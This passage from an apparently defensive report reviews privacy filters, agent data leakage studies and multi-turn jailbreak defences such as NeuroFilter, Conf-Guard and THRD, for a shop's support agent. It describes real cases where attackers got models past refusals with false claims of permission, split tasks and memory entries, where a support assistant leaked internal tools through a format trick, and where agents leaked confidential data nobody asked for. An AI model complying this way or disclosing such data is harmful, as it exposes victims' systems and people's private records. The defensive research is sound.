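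GLiNER2 had the highest detection rate, at 98%, but it seems to have flagged almost everything. Using it as a filter would therefore block nearly every reply. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of leaks caught with the share of flags that were right. GLiNER2's scores imply that it flagged all or nearly all of the 253 answers that contained no leak, while the pattern filter's scores imply no false alarms.

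Results also varied with the model that wrote the answers. The Claude Opus judge caught all 1,094 leaks from Mixtral and 1,086 of the 1,090 from Llama 3.3, but only 61% of those from DeepSeek-R1. If the shop changed the model behind its support agent, it would need to retest its filter.

Patterns take almost no compute to run, and anyone can read them. GLiNER2 is a small model with 205 million parameters. A judge requires a call to a second large model for every answer, and that model has to read the leaked data. During development, Ahrend and colleagues found that a judge could give long replies that risked leaking the data again, so they restricted it to a short, fixed output format.

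Newer filters do much better on ordinary text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small open model that labels each part of a text as one of eight types of private data or none. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall (the share of personal data found) of 98% on a standard benchmark. In stress tests, recall was 63% on text with unusual spacing and 67% on text that spelled out digits as words. OpenAI says the filter helps reduce exposure but is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee".

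Missing context lowered recall even more. Recall was 86% when a description such as "my home landline" came just before the value, but 58% on bare values. For phone numbers, it fell from 92% to 32%. This matters in a conversation because the description may be in the customer's question and the value in the agent's reply, so a filter that receives only the reply gets a string of digits with no description. Giving it the earlier turns should help, although de Bourcy and colleagues found that recall fell as the description got farther from the value.

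Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the same filter on 32 datasets. On English customer-support text, which is closest to the shop's case, the filter's recall was 84%, but only 46% of the passages it marked were correct. Some of the errors may have been near misses, because a passage counted as correct only if its boundaries were exactly right. The F1 score was 0.98 for emails, 0.39 for names and 0.30 for addresses. Overall, the filter scored 0.60, compared with 0.43 for Microsoft's Presidio.

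Uppala also found that an older language model, fine-tuned on about 500 labelled examples, outperformed OpenAI's filter on a general English dataset. On French, German and Spanish support text, 100 examples were enough. A shop might therefore get better results by fine-tuning a model on a few hundred of its own labelled chats than by using any ready-made filter.

Filters are easier to compare fairly at the same false alarm rate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 0.25% of ordinary chatbot text. At that limit, a version of GLiNER2 found between 72% and 82% of credit card numbers, depending on how the researchers labelled the data, and the paper's own model found about 99%. All the filters found more than 99% of emails. GLiNER2 can evidently be useful with a suitable threshold, but its recall is then well below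 the 98% in the earlier table.

None of these filters can reliably catch data that changes form. Patterns match how text looks, but what a reader learns depends on what the text means. A description can identify someone without naming them. A reversible code can change every character, and a filter that checks only the output has no information about what the reader can decode, as Glukhov and colleagues argued. If an agent gives out a number in parts over several replies, no single reply matches the pattern for the whole number. *CAMP* (2026) addresses this last problem by masking personal data based on what has accumulated over the whole conversation.

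Unlike a general-purpose filter, the code around an agent's model has access to the exact values the lookup tool returned. The developer can make that code search each reply for those values, ignoring spaces and capitalization, which is how Ahrend and colleagues counted leaks. This search would catch a stranger's name as easily as an email address, but it would miss a rephrased or encoded value.

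### Data that the wrong person receives

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 that privacy means an appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. Under this theory, called contextual integrity, a disclosure violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls the theory the standard framework in this field and lists five things that determine whether a flow is appropriate: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is passed on.

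The shop's rule about addresses depends on whether the address belongs to the person receiving it, which code can check by comparing the logged-in account with the owner of the record. Other cases are harder to check. For example, a courier needs the customer's address but shouldn't be told why the customer wanted a refund, and the database may not contain a rule about that.

If developers leave this judgement to the model, small changes in how they describe the recipient can affect it. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four models the same confidential records, data policy and requests in 222 scenarios. They varied one sentence, which described the recipient as either a person using a secure portal or an AI agent in an automated pipeline. They also varied the output format, and collected 3,464 responses.

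When answering in plain text, the models leaked personal data in 83.3% of responses to a human and 94.8% of responses to an agent. The gap was 24 percentage points for healthcare records and about 20 for financial ones, but under three for legal and corporate records, which the models nearly always leaked to both. When the models had to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, the rates were nearly equal, at 82.6% for a human and 83.1% for an agent.

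The rates are high partly because the scenarios were designed to provoke leaks. In a version without adversarial requests, the rate was 12%. The models are also from 2024, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

In a follow-up with GPT-4o, the researchers added a third recipient, a human software engineer. The model leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be chance, so GPT-4o may have become less careful with technical recipients in general rather than agents specifically. Llama 3.3 had the largest gap in the main experiment, at 23 points, but showed no significant effect in the follow-up.

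The result matters for any agent that passes work to another. When the shop's triage agent writes a summary for its refund agent, it may include more of the customer's record than it would show the customer, and a filter on the final reply does not check that summary. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend auditing tool-call arguments and messages between agents, as well as replies to people.

### Leaks without an attacker

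Agents also disclose too much when nobody is trying to trick them. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current agents on 936 office tasks involving applications such as email, documents and calendars. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra sends the hiring manager details from a confidential background check. The request didn't mention the background check, and the agent didn't need it.

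The researchers decided what counted as a leak by having a language model judge each disclosure from the viewpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They classed an item as protected only if the model judged its disclosure a leak from all three viewpoints, and then checked the item against the text of a privacy policy or law. They also checked that the agent could complete each task without the protected items.

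The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Running each task five times raised the rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. These rates probably overstate the risk in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. But people do ask for such briefings, and none of the instructions asked for protected data.

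Agents leaked credit card numbers in 17.1% of cases and social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. They were best at protecting the data that filters also find most easily. A pattern filter could have stopped some of the card number leaks, but could do little about preferences because they have no fixed form. A filter that masked every booking detail would be useless to an agent that arranges travel.

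*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak more personal data in longer conversations. Two agents, each with a profile of personal facts about its user, discussed a task such as negotiating with a landlord. The leakage rate was the share of inappropriate facts that the first agent disclosed at any point in the conversation. When conversations went from one turn to six, the rate tripled for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, from about 1.6% to 4.9%. It stayed flat for a larger model from the same family and rose by about 40% for Llama 3.1 8B, from a very low base.

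The first two turns usually leaked the most, and later turns added less and less. Some of the increase is expected simply because the conversations are longer. Instructing Qwen3-4B-Thinking to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before sharing anything cut the growth in leakage from about 3.1-fold to 1.5-fold.

Models that were more useful also leaked more. Llama 3.1 8B shared only about a quarter of the facts that its tasks required and leaked under 1% of those it should have withheld, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking shared 40% and leaked 4%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that usefulness and leakage are linked in current systems, but they tested only seven open models, none with more than 70 billion parameters.

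Leakage also seems to depend on the number of people in the conversation. *MuPPET* (2026) reports that agents leak substantially more in group conversations than in one-to-one conversations, and that existing defences only partly reduce the leakage and make the agents less useful.

### NeuroFilter

A filter can also use the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces to represent the text so far. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise from these numbers when a user is trying to get information they shouldn't have.

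For a single message, the probe is a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation a. The score a · w is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Training sets the weights so that this score is high for prompts that seek forbidden data and low for legitimate ones. If the score reaches a threshold, the software stops the model before it writes a reply.

An attacker who spreads the attempt over several turns may never send a message with a high score. Das and Fioretto therefore also measure how the activations change from one turn to the next. If a₀ is the starting activation and aₜ is the activation after turn t, a second probe scores each change and adds up the scores:

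Cₜ = (a₁ − a₀) · w + (a₂ − a₁) · w + … + (aₜ − aₜ₋₁) · w

Suppose the threshold is 1 and three turns score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. No single turn reaches the threshold, but the total after the third is 1.2, so the filter stops the conversation. The intermediate activations cancel out in the sum, leaving Cₜ = (aₜ − a₀) · w, so the total depends only on the initial and current activations. If a conversation drifts towards forbidden data and then returns to its starting point, the total returns to zero.

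In the main test, an agent with a patient's records spoke with a caller from an insurance company, who was allowed to have the details of a claim but not the rest of the medical history. The test used 80 conversations, half for training and half for testing. The filter flagged every attack within three turns on each of three open models.

The paper reports a false alarm rate of 0.05% for one of these models, Qwen 2.5 32B. The test was too small to produce that rate, since one false alarm among even 40 conversations would be 2.5%. The intended figure may be 5%. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety model, missed 65% of the same attacks and flagged every legitimate conversation.

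The filter also worked against attack methods it hadn't trained on, including Crescendo and GOAT, but with the original threshold it took up to seven turns to flag every attack. A threshold of zero reduced this to five turns and led to a false alarm in one legitimate conversation. An alarm on the fifth turn helps only if the agent hasn't already disclosed the data. These were general-purpose jailbreaks, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who designs messages to evade the probe.

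Attacks that split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions were harder to detect. On 900 conversations, half of them such attacks, accuracy averaged 87% to 89% across three models. An error rate of 11% to 13% may still be too high for a busy shop, where nearly all customers are honest.

NeuroFilter is fast because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. It adds about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 for Llama Guard. But the developer needs access to those activations, which providers of closed models generally don't offer. A shop could use NeuroFilter with an open model on its own servers, but not with one it rents through an ordinary API.

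The probes are also narrow. The weights for the insurance task had almost nothing in common with those for a scheduling task on the same model, so each task needs its own training data. Accuracy fell when Das and Fioretto applied a probe to a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on, and they recommend retraining after any such change. Because the probes detect bad intent in the user's messages, they wouldn't help with the leaks in *AgentCIScope*, where the user had no bad intent.

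### Keeping the data from the model

The alternative is data minimisation, which means giving a system only the personal data it needs for its task. Like masking a record before the model reads it, this protects the withheld data however long the conversation is or however clever the user's messages are. There are three main ways to do this in an agent, and the shop could use all of them.

**Field-level access control** limits which parts of a record a tool returns. For a refund, the shop's lookup tool could return the item, price and delivery status, but not the address or date of birth. The code should take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model's tool call, so a request for another customer's record returns nothing. The developer has to build this into the tools. El Yagoubi and colleagues point out that neither MCP nor A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents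 to tools and to each other, includes field-level controls.

The drawback of withholding data is that someone must decide in advance which fields each task needs. If a customer asks an unusual question, the agent may not have the answer and will need to make another tool call or pass the case to staff.

**Tokenisation** replaces a value with a random stand-in, such as "ADDRESS_7F". It is unrelated to the tokens that language models process. The code keeps a table, which the model can't access, that links each stand-in to its real value. The model can write "We'll send it to ADDRESS_7F", and the code inserts the address just before the customer receives the message.

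The code must check the recipient before it restores the value. Otherwise, someone who persuades the model to send the stand-in to a new email address will receive the real data. The stand-in should also be random rather than, for example, a plain hash of a phone number, because there are few enough phone numbers that an attacker can hash them all and look for a match.

When a placeholder replaces an address, the model can pass the address along but can't reason about it. It won't notice if the postcode belongs to a different town, and it can't tell the customer whether the shop delivers there unless another tool checks.

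A tool can sometimes give the model a yes or no instead of the record. To verify a customer's identity, the model could send the date of birth the customer typed to a tool that replies only "match" or "no match". For a refund, a tool could report whether the order qualifies without returning the customer's history. The identity tool should accept only complete dates and lock after a few failures, because an attacker could otherwise combine enough permitted answers to work out the withheld date, as with the pay averages.

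For the support agent, the choices might look like this:

| Data | What the model receives | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | A random stand-in | The agent can't spot a mistake in the address |
| Date of birth | Match or no match | The agent can't help someone who mistyped it |
| Card number | Nothing, because the payment system refunds the original card | The agent can't say which card will get the money |
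| Earlier refunds | Whether this refund is within the limit | The agent can't explain a refusal in detail |
| Other customers' records | Nothing | The agent can't help someone who calls for a relative |

None of the experiments above tested this combination, so the case for it rests mainly on the fact that an agent can't leak data it doesn't have. The loss of usefulness is easier to demonstrate. Das and Fioretto compared NeuroFilter with a set of "firewalls" that used language models to filter the agent's input, the data it received and its output. Only 2.5% of attacks got past the firewalls. But the firewalls also removed the details that the insurance caller legitimately needed, and the agent's completion rate for honest requests fell from 100% to 0%.

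That result came from removing the wrong fields, and a developer who knows the task can better choose which to remove. The tasks in *AgentCIScope* didn't require any of the protected data, so an agent without it could in principle have completed them all. But Guo and colleagues placed the protected items in the same emails and documents as the information the agent needed. Field-level control can withhold an address that has its own column in a database, but it can't withhold one sentence of an email and let the agent read the next.

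The shop would have the same problem with the notes staff add to orders, which may mention a customer's illness or a neighbour's phone number. If the lookup tool leaves the notes out, the agent won't have a record of any refund that staff have already promised. If the shop filters the notes instead, some of the personal data will still get through.

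## What records from real attacks and deployed systems show

Most of the attackers in the experiments were researchers, competition entrants or language models. Criminals choose their own methods, and some of their conversations with AI tools have become public. In most of these cases, they misused their own agents, such as coding assistants on their own computers, and had to get past the model's safety training and the provider's monitoring. Someone who manipulates another organisation's agent, such as the shop's, also has to get past that organisation's action checks and personal-data filters. Logs of criminals using their own tools are therefore evidence of how models respond to dishonest users, but not of how well a company's checks and filters work.

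### Logs that attackers exposed by mistake

AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini record prompts on the user's machine. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, draws on a collection of these logs from attackers. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

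Most of the attackers got the models to comply, and Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Often, attackers only had to claim, without proof, that they owned the target system. Other attackers described their work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays people to report flaws. Some split a risky job across several sessions and files.

A few attackers wrote the claim of permission into the tool's persistent memory, so they didn't have to argue for it again in any later session. Starting a new session normally removes the effect of earlier persuasion, but not when the claim is stored in memory. A developer could instead have the tool treat anything in memory as an unverified statement by the user.

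The most thorough case of splitting was Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions without human help. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, and none of the agents had the overall goal. Talos found successful intrusions, mainly in South-East Asia, and little or no sign that a model had refused a request. The safeguard that failed here judged each request separately.

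Cisco has since released a possible remedy, a rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across a sequence of harmless actions (Townsend, 2026, *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*). Criminals won't install it on their own agents, so it could help against something like Hephaestus only if the model's provider or the victim had a record of the actions.

Models did refuse some requests in the logs, but the refusals rarely ended the matter.

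| What the attacker was doing | What the model objected to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to flood websites with traffic | Further work, once the purpose was clear | The model had already supplied the basic tool, and the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| Sending bulk email to old addresses | Misleading messages to people who hadn't signed up | The model withdrew its objection after an unsupported claim that the recipients were former users |
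| Looking for flaws in Telegram apps | The search itself | The attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work |
| Testing Brazilian websites | Running an exploit on a live site without written authorisation | In other conversations, the model accepted claims of ownership and helped to try about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked |

The timing of a refusal mattered in the website-flooding case because, by the time the attacker's requests made the purpose obvious, the model could only withhold improvements. Better safety training can't prevent the switch to an uncensored model, but that problem is less relevant to the shop, whose customers can't replace the model behind its support agent.

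Attackers can weaken some safeguards on their own agents directly. One attacker had a settings file that approved 121 types of command in advance, so the coding tool could run them with few approval prompts. These prompts protect an honest user from an agent's mistakes, but they don't protect anyone else when the user is the attacker.

These logs can't show how often guardrails work, because Talos doesn't report how many attackers tried and gave up. The sample probably overstates how often attackers succeed, since those who stopped after a refusal would have had fewer tools and stolen files to leave exposed. It probably also understates how sophisticated attackers are, since those who leave their files exposed may use cruder methods than careful ones do. The logs are good evidence that attackers can get past guardrails by simply claiming to have permission, but much weaker evidence that this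 usually works.

It is also hard to tell which conversations were failures. One user's workspace listed the systems that a real bug bounty allowed people to test, and Cisco Talos concluded that the user was probably a genuine researcher. The model was right to help, but a criminal could write such a list too. Biasini told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

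### Records from a provider

A model's provider can investigate misuse without waiting for attackers to make mistakes, because prompts pass through its servers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed cases that Anthropic had investigated over a year and matched them to ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques. They argue that the results challenge the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or number of techniques is a good guide to risk. This fits the Talos logs, in which crude arguments sometimes led to serious intrusions.

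Anthropic's records include only detected misuse, so they might omit an attacker who split a task well enough to look like several ordinary customers.

Careless amateurs feature heavily in exposed logs, but more capable attackers also misuse commercial models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated Claude into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). A few of the attempts succeeded.

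### The intrusions into Mexican government systems

The best-documented single case is a set of attacks on Mexico in which the attacker used Claude. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) dates their start to 27 December 2025, based on logs from the attacker's server. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, had already published its findings in February 2026. Both companies had access to the attacker's conversations with Claude, so they could see what the model refused.

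The attacker presented the intrusion as an authorised bug-bounty test. Claude refused at first, citing its safety policies. It also objected to deleting logs and hiding the command history, because a genuine tester needs to document their work. According to Gambit's account in The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), the attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan, and Claude complied. It then ran thousands of commands on government networks, although Anthropic said Claude still refused some requests during the campaign.

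Claude had therefore detected a useful sign of an attack, but its refusal did not stop the same person from continuing with a different approach. A safeguard outside the model could have counted the refusals and suspended the account or passed it to a human reviewer. Anthropic did ban the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims. It also said that it trains its models on such cases and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes probes that can disrupt misuse.

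It is less clear whether gradual persuasion made Claude comply. Oasis Security describes an attacker who kept changing the scenario until Claude cooperated, while Gambit attributes the breakthrough to the attacker abandoning the back-and-forth. Both accounts could be true if the earlier refusals helped the attacker work out what to write. In that case, Claude might have complied without the earlier turns.

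The attacker also consulted ChatGPT. Gambit said ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks and avoiding detection, while OpenAI said its tools had refused the attempts to violate its usage policies. Both statements could be true if some of the questions looked like ordinary network administration questions.

Gambit estimated that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico's tax authority said it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it hadn't identified one either, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. Claims Journal reported that Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Gambit therefore had a commercial reason to seek attention.

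Oasis Security found about 150 gigabytes of stolen data on the attacker's infrastructure, including civil registry records and passwords for a regional water system. This is strong evidence that the attacker got into some government systems, but it doesn't establish how many taxpayers' records were in the stolen data.

Other details vary between reports. Gambit's February account described about a month of activity, but its April technical report covered nine agencies and activity up to mid-February. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group, while SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* attributes it to a single hacker. SC Media also reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands.

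Other safeguards failed besides Claude's refusals. According to Oasis Security, some of the government portals lacked limits on repeated logins, account lockouts or strong authentication. Those controls would have made the intrusion harder whatever the attacker told Claude, and even if the attacker had not used AI.

### A support assistant that refused 129 times

Quarkslab, a security company, tested a system much closer to the shop's agent. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a red-team exercise on a customer's support assistant in a pre-production environment (a separate set-up for testing). The assistant had instructions in its system prompt not to disclose information about itself. The testers made more than 200 attempts, both manually and with software that could run single prompts and whole conversations.

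The first 129 attempts, which asked the assistant in various ways to say something about itself, failed. The testers then imposed a format on the answer instead of asking for information. The 130th attempt also failed, but the 131st produced a leak.

The assistant disclosed the names of its internal agents, the tools it used and the arguments it sent them, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures for support staff, but never its system prompt. Once the testers had found the weakness, they needed only a small script to collect the internal documents one subject at a time.

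A long run of refusals is evidence only about the kinds of attack that people tried. Someone who had stopped the test after 129 failures might have concluded that the assistant was secure, because zero successes in 129 independent attempts of equal strength would normally mean a success rate below about 2.3%. But the attempts were variations on one idea, so they revealed very little about whether a different idea would work. The same caution applies to the email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts by the public.

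The testers replayed promising attempts in fresh sessions until they worked reliably. The final attack didn't need the earlier conversation, so this case is weak support for a filter that looks for gradual escalation. The 129 refusals might still have been useful to a defender, because a monitor that linked the sessions could have detected someone repeatedly asking the assistant about itself well before the leak.

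El Yadini recommends filtering the output, because the system prompt's instruction addressed suspicious questions and the successful request didn't look suspicious. Filtering is more promising for this than for finding names. Tool calls and document metadata have fixed structures and field names that should never appear in a reply to a customer, so ordinary code can detect them. A filter would be less reliable against a reply that paraphrased an internal procedure.

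El Yadini's claim that output filtering is the only fix that holds seems too strong, because a developer could also keep some of this material out of the model's context. A support assistant needs some documents to answer questions, but it probably doesn't need the safety classifier's output or staff-only procedures.

The article reproduces the attack on a mock health insurer's assistant running on GPT-4.1 mini, because the customer's model was unknown. The mock-up shows how the leak works, but its success rate wouldn't apply to the original system.

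### Attacks that go around the safeguard

Filters can also fail because the harmful part of a message is unreadable when they check it. Townsend (2026), in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, reports that researchers encrypted malicious instructions, which the system then decrypted inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area for running code. This resembles the theoretical result by Ball and colleagues, in which a filter can't detect an instruction that the model later uncovers. The natural remedy is to check the text again after decryption, along with any action it leads to.

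Another group of flaws let attackers bypass the model altogether. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi called their work on these flaws CoreBreak. Veracode's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* explains that this differs from prompt injection because the vulnerable software accepted what looked like a tool call from the model without confirming where it came from.

AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a security bulletin from 4 August, credits Ivgi and Ingber with reporting one such flaw in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. Normally, the service runs a tool after the model requests it. The flaw let a logged-in user supply the tool call, which the service could then run without consulting the model or applying the security controls around it. The attacker could use only the tools the developer had given the agent. Amazon fixed the problem on its own servers, which now reject tool calls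 supplied this way.

*CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a related flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit. Someone who could alter the session history could forge a confirmation and run an unauthorised tool. The software did not check whether the tool belonged to that agent, whether it required confirmation, or whether the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

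Neither flaw depended on persuasion, so a model that refused every improper request would still have been vulnerable. The shop should therefore put the check where every refund has to pass through it, including any that the model didn't request. If a refund needs approval, the code should also compare the order, recipient and amount with what the staff member approved.

### Simple attacks in the records, elaborate ones in the papers

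The mix of methods in published research is very different from that in the Talos logs. Most of the multi-turn jailbreaks in the 2026 review combined several techniques, and only three split a goal across sessions. Talos found that splitting a goal was effective in practice, as were simple claims of permission.

Part of the difference is probably that researchers need a new method to publish, while criminals can stop at the first one that works. Benchmarks also often use requests that would be harmful whoever made them, such as asking for instructions for a weapon, whereas testing a server is legitimate if the owner has agreed to it. A false claim of permission to test a server therefore changes the answer the model should give.

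Refunds also depend on facts outside the conversation, so the records are relevant to the shop even though the criminals used their own agents. The experiments by Nakash and colleagues suggest the same, since plain requests to their airline agent worked more often than a generic jailbreak.

The shop can deal with false claims more easily than a model provider can. Anthropic can't easily find out whether a user owns a particular server, but the shop's code can look up who placed an order. Jain and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how readily they accept such claims. Exposed logs can't provide this kind of comparison because the models in them weren't given the same requests.

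Developers still can't ignore the elaborate methods. Careful attackers may already use them without leaving public logs, and if providers get better at rejecting unsupported claims, other attackers will have more reason to try them.

There is less public evidence about attacks on companies' own assistants. Testers and researchers, rather than criminals, found the weaknesses in the Amazon service and in the assistant run by Quarkslab's customer. A shop that paid a few wrongful refunds would have little reason to publish the conversations, and might not know the customers had lied.

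Biasini advises companies to log what AI agents do on their networks and to build their own protections instead of relying on the model's. A useful log for the shop would link each session to an account and an order, and would separate the refunds the model refused, those it requested and those the code paid. Staff could then check a random sample of all sessions, including those that raised no alarm, to estimate how often attacks succeed, which the public records can't show.

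## Tests of defences that read the whole conversation

The shop can use a random sample of past sessions to estimate how often attacks succeed, but this can't stop an attack in progress. Stopping one requires a safeguard that judges each session while it is still running and looks at more than one turn.

The most direct way to check a whole conversation is to give a classifier the full transcript after every turn. This takes more computation as the session grows, and the extra text doesn't always help. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, tested a small safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, with and without the earlier turns. On five of six datasets, it let more attacks through with the history than without it, at the same false alarm rate. On one of those five, the attack success rate was 60.6% with the history and 22.6% without it. A larger model might make better use of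 the earlier turns.

A safeguard can also update a risk score after each turn, as NeuroFilter does using the model's activations. Or it can link sessions by account or similar content and judge them together.

### Conf-Guard

Conf-Guard ends a conversation when a score falls to a threshold. A low score means a jailbreak is likely. Zhang and colleagues build the score from two parts.

The classifier part is −log(p), where p is the probability that the latest turn is a jailbreak, according to an existing safety classifier. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1% gives a score of 4.6 and 90% gives 0.1. The outlier part measures how unusual the turn is. The software converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless ones. The outlier score is minus the average distance to those five. The developer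 can add the two parts, or give each its own threshold and stop when either or both reach it.

The outlier part and most of the classifiers use only the latest turn, so two mildly suspicious turns don't add up to a serious one. The rest of the conversation matters mainly when the developer sets the threshold.

To choose a threshold that stops a share γ of attacks, the developer collects n attack conversations and marks the first unsafe reply in each. For each conversation, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would have ended it before that reply appeared. The developer then sorts these n values from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n + 1) × γ, rounded up. With 99 attacks and a target of 95%, this is the 95th lowest value.

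The method is called conformal calibration, and the reason it works is fairly simple. If the next attack comes from the same source as the 99, the threshold needed to stop it is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no higher than the chosen value. In symbols,

Pr[τ ≤ τ*] ≥ γ,

where τ is the last turn the user sees and τ* is the last turn before the first unsafe reply. The guarantee doesn't depend on which model or classifier the developer uses, and attackers may change their approach during a conversation.

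Conf-Guard's guarantee is an average over all attacks, so a system could meet a 95% target by stopping every crude attack while missing most of the expert ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since ending every conversation at the start would satisfy it. With fewer than 19 calibration attacks, Conf-Guard has to do this to meet a 95% target.

To test it, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini and GPT models write attacks using 13 known strategies. They also replayed the human-written jailbreaks from the Scale AI study, along with harmless conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs. For each source, they included a version in which they told the target model to be more compliant, so that fewer attacks would fail regardless of the safeguard. The table gives attack success rates when each safeguard wrongly ended 5% of harmless conversations.

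| Attacks | Target model | Conf-Guard | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Compliant | 47.2% | 56.2% |
| Written by people | Normal | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| Written by Gemini | Compliant | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Written by Gemini | Normal | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Written by GPT | Compliant | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Written by GPT | Normal | 3.8% | 5.8% |

On model-written attacks, Conf-Guard did about as well as the best existing classifier. It did better on human-written attacks, but each of those sets had fewer than 90 test attacks, so the margins of error are around 10 percentage points.

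At a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer could guarantee to stop 97% of GPT's attacks on the compliant model but only 44.5% of the human-written ones. Guaranteeing to stop more of the human-written attacks would mean ending more honest conversations.

The guarantee weakens when real attackers differ from those in the calibration data, because the next attack is then no longer equally likely to fall at any position in the order. Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on ten strategies and tested it on the other three, including Crescendo. The guarantee held for most, but not all, of the underlying classifiers. An attacker who keeps trying until a conversation gets through is a harder case, because that conversation is by definition one the threshold misses.

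In the standard version, the model writes its reply, Conf-Guard scores it, and the software withholds it if the score is too low. With this version, the shop would have to hold back tool calls as well as text, or the agent could pay a refund before the score was ready. An alternative version decides from the user's message, before the model replies.

### THRD

The defence in *THRD* needs neither training nor calibration attacks. Instead, it prompts a language model to make three judgements. One rates the current message from 1 to 5, another decides whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent, and the last decides whether the model's reply may help someone cause harm. A formula then combines them:

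F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βr²).

R is the rating of the current message. The values h and r come from the previous turn's judgements of the history and the reply, and each is either zero or a fixed positive number. The constants α and β set their weights.

If a message gets a rating R of 3 and the square root is 2, the history adds half of that, or 1, so the score F is 4. THRD refuses messages that score above 3.5, so it would refuse this one. After a harmless conversation, the same message would score 3, and the model would answer it under extra safety instructions. Below 2, the model answers normally. The history matters less as R rises, because a rating of 5 is enough for a refusal by itself.

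THRD also adds a penalty if the score hasn't fallen over three turns. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

The researchers tested THRD on two small open models against the X-Teaming and Tempest attacks. The attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without a defence, and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with THRD. In one set of tests, removing THRD's judgement of the conversation history raised the success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%, and allowing the conversation to continue after a refusal raised it to 5.2%. More than 70% of X-Teaming's attacks got past the first turn, but THRD stopped most of them on the second.

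The results on false alarms are less convincing. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4% on one model and from 16.0% to 18.8% on the other. XSTest uses single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often THRD would interrupt a long, honest conversation. The penalty for a score that hasn't fallen could add to these interruptions, because as written it also applies to a score that stays level, and a single mistake would then end the customer's session.

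THRD added about 15 seconds per turn on one model and 22 on the other, using a single graphics card, and spent most of that time analysing the conversation history. THRD also judges each reply only after the user has received it, to raise the risk score on the next turn. That may be acceptable when an attacker needs several replies to get anything useful, but a single reply can disclose a stranger's address.

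### Constitutional Classifiers

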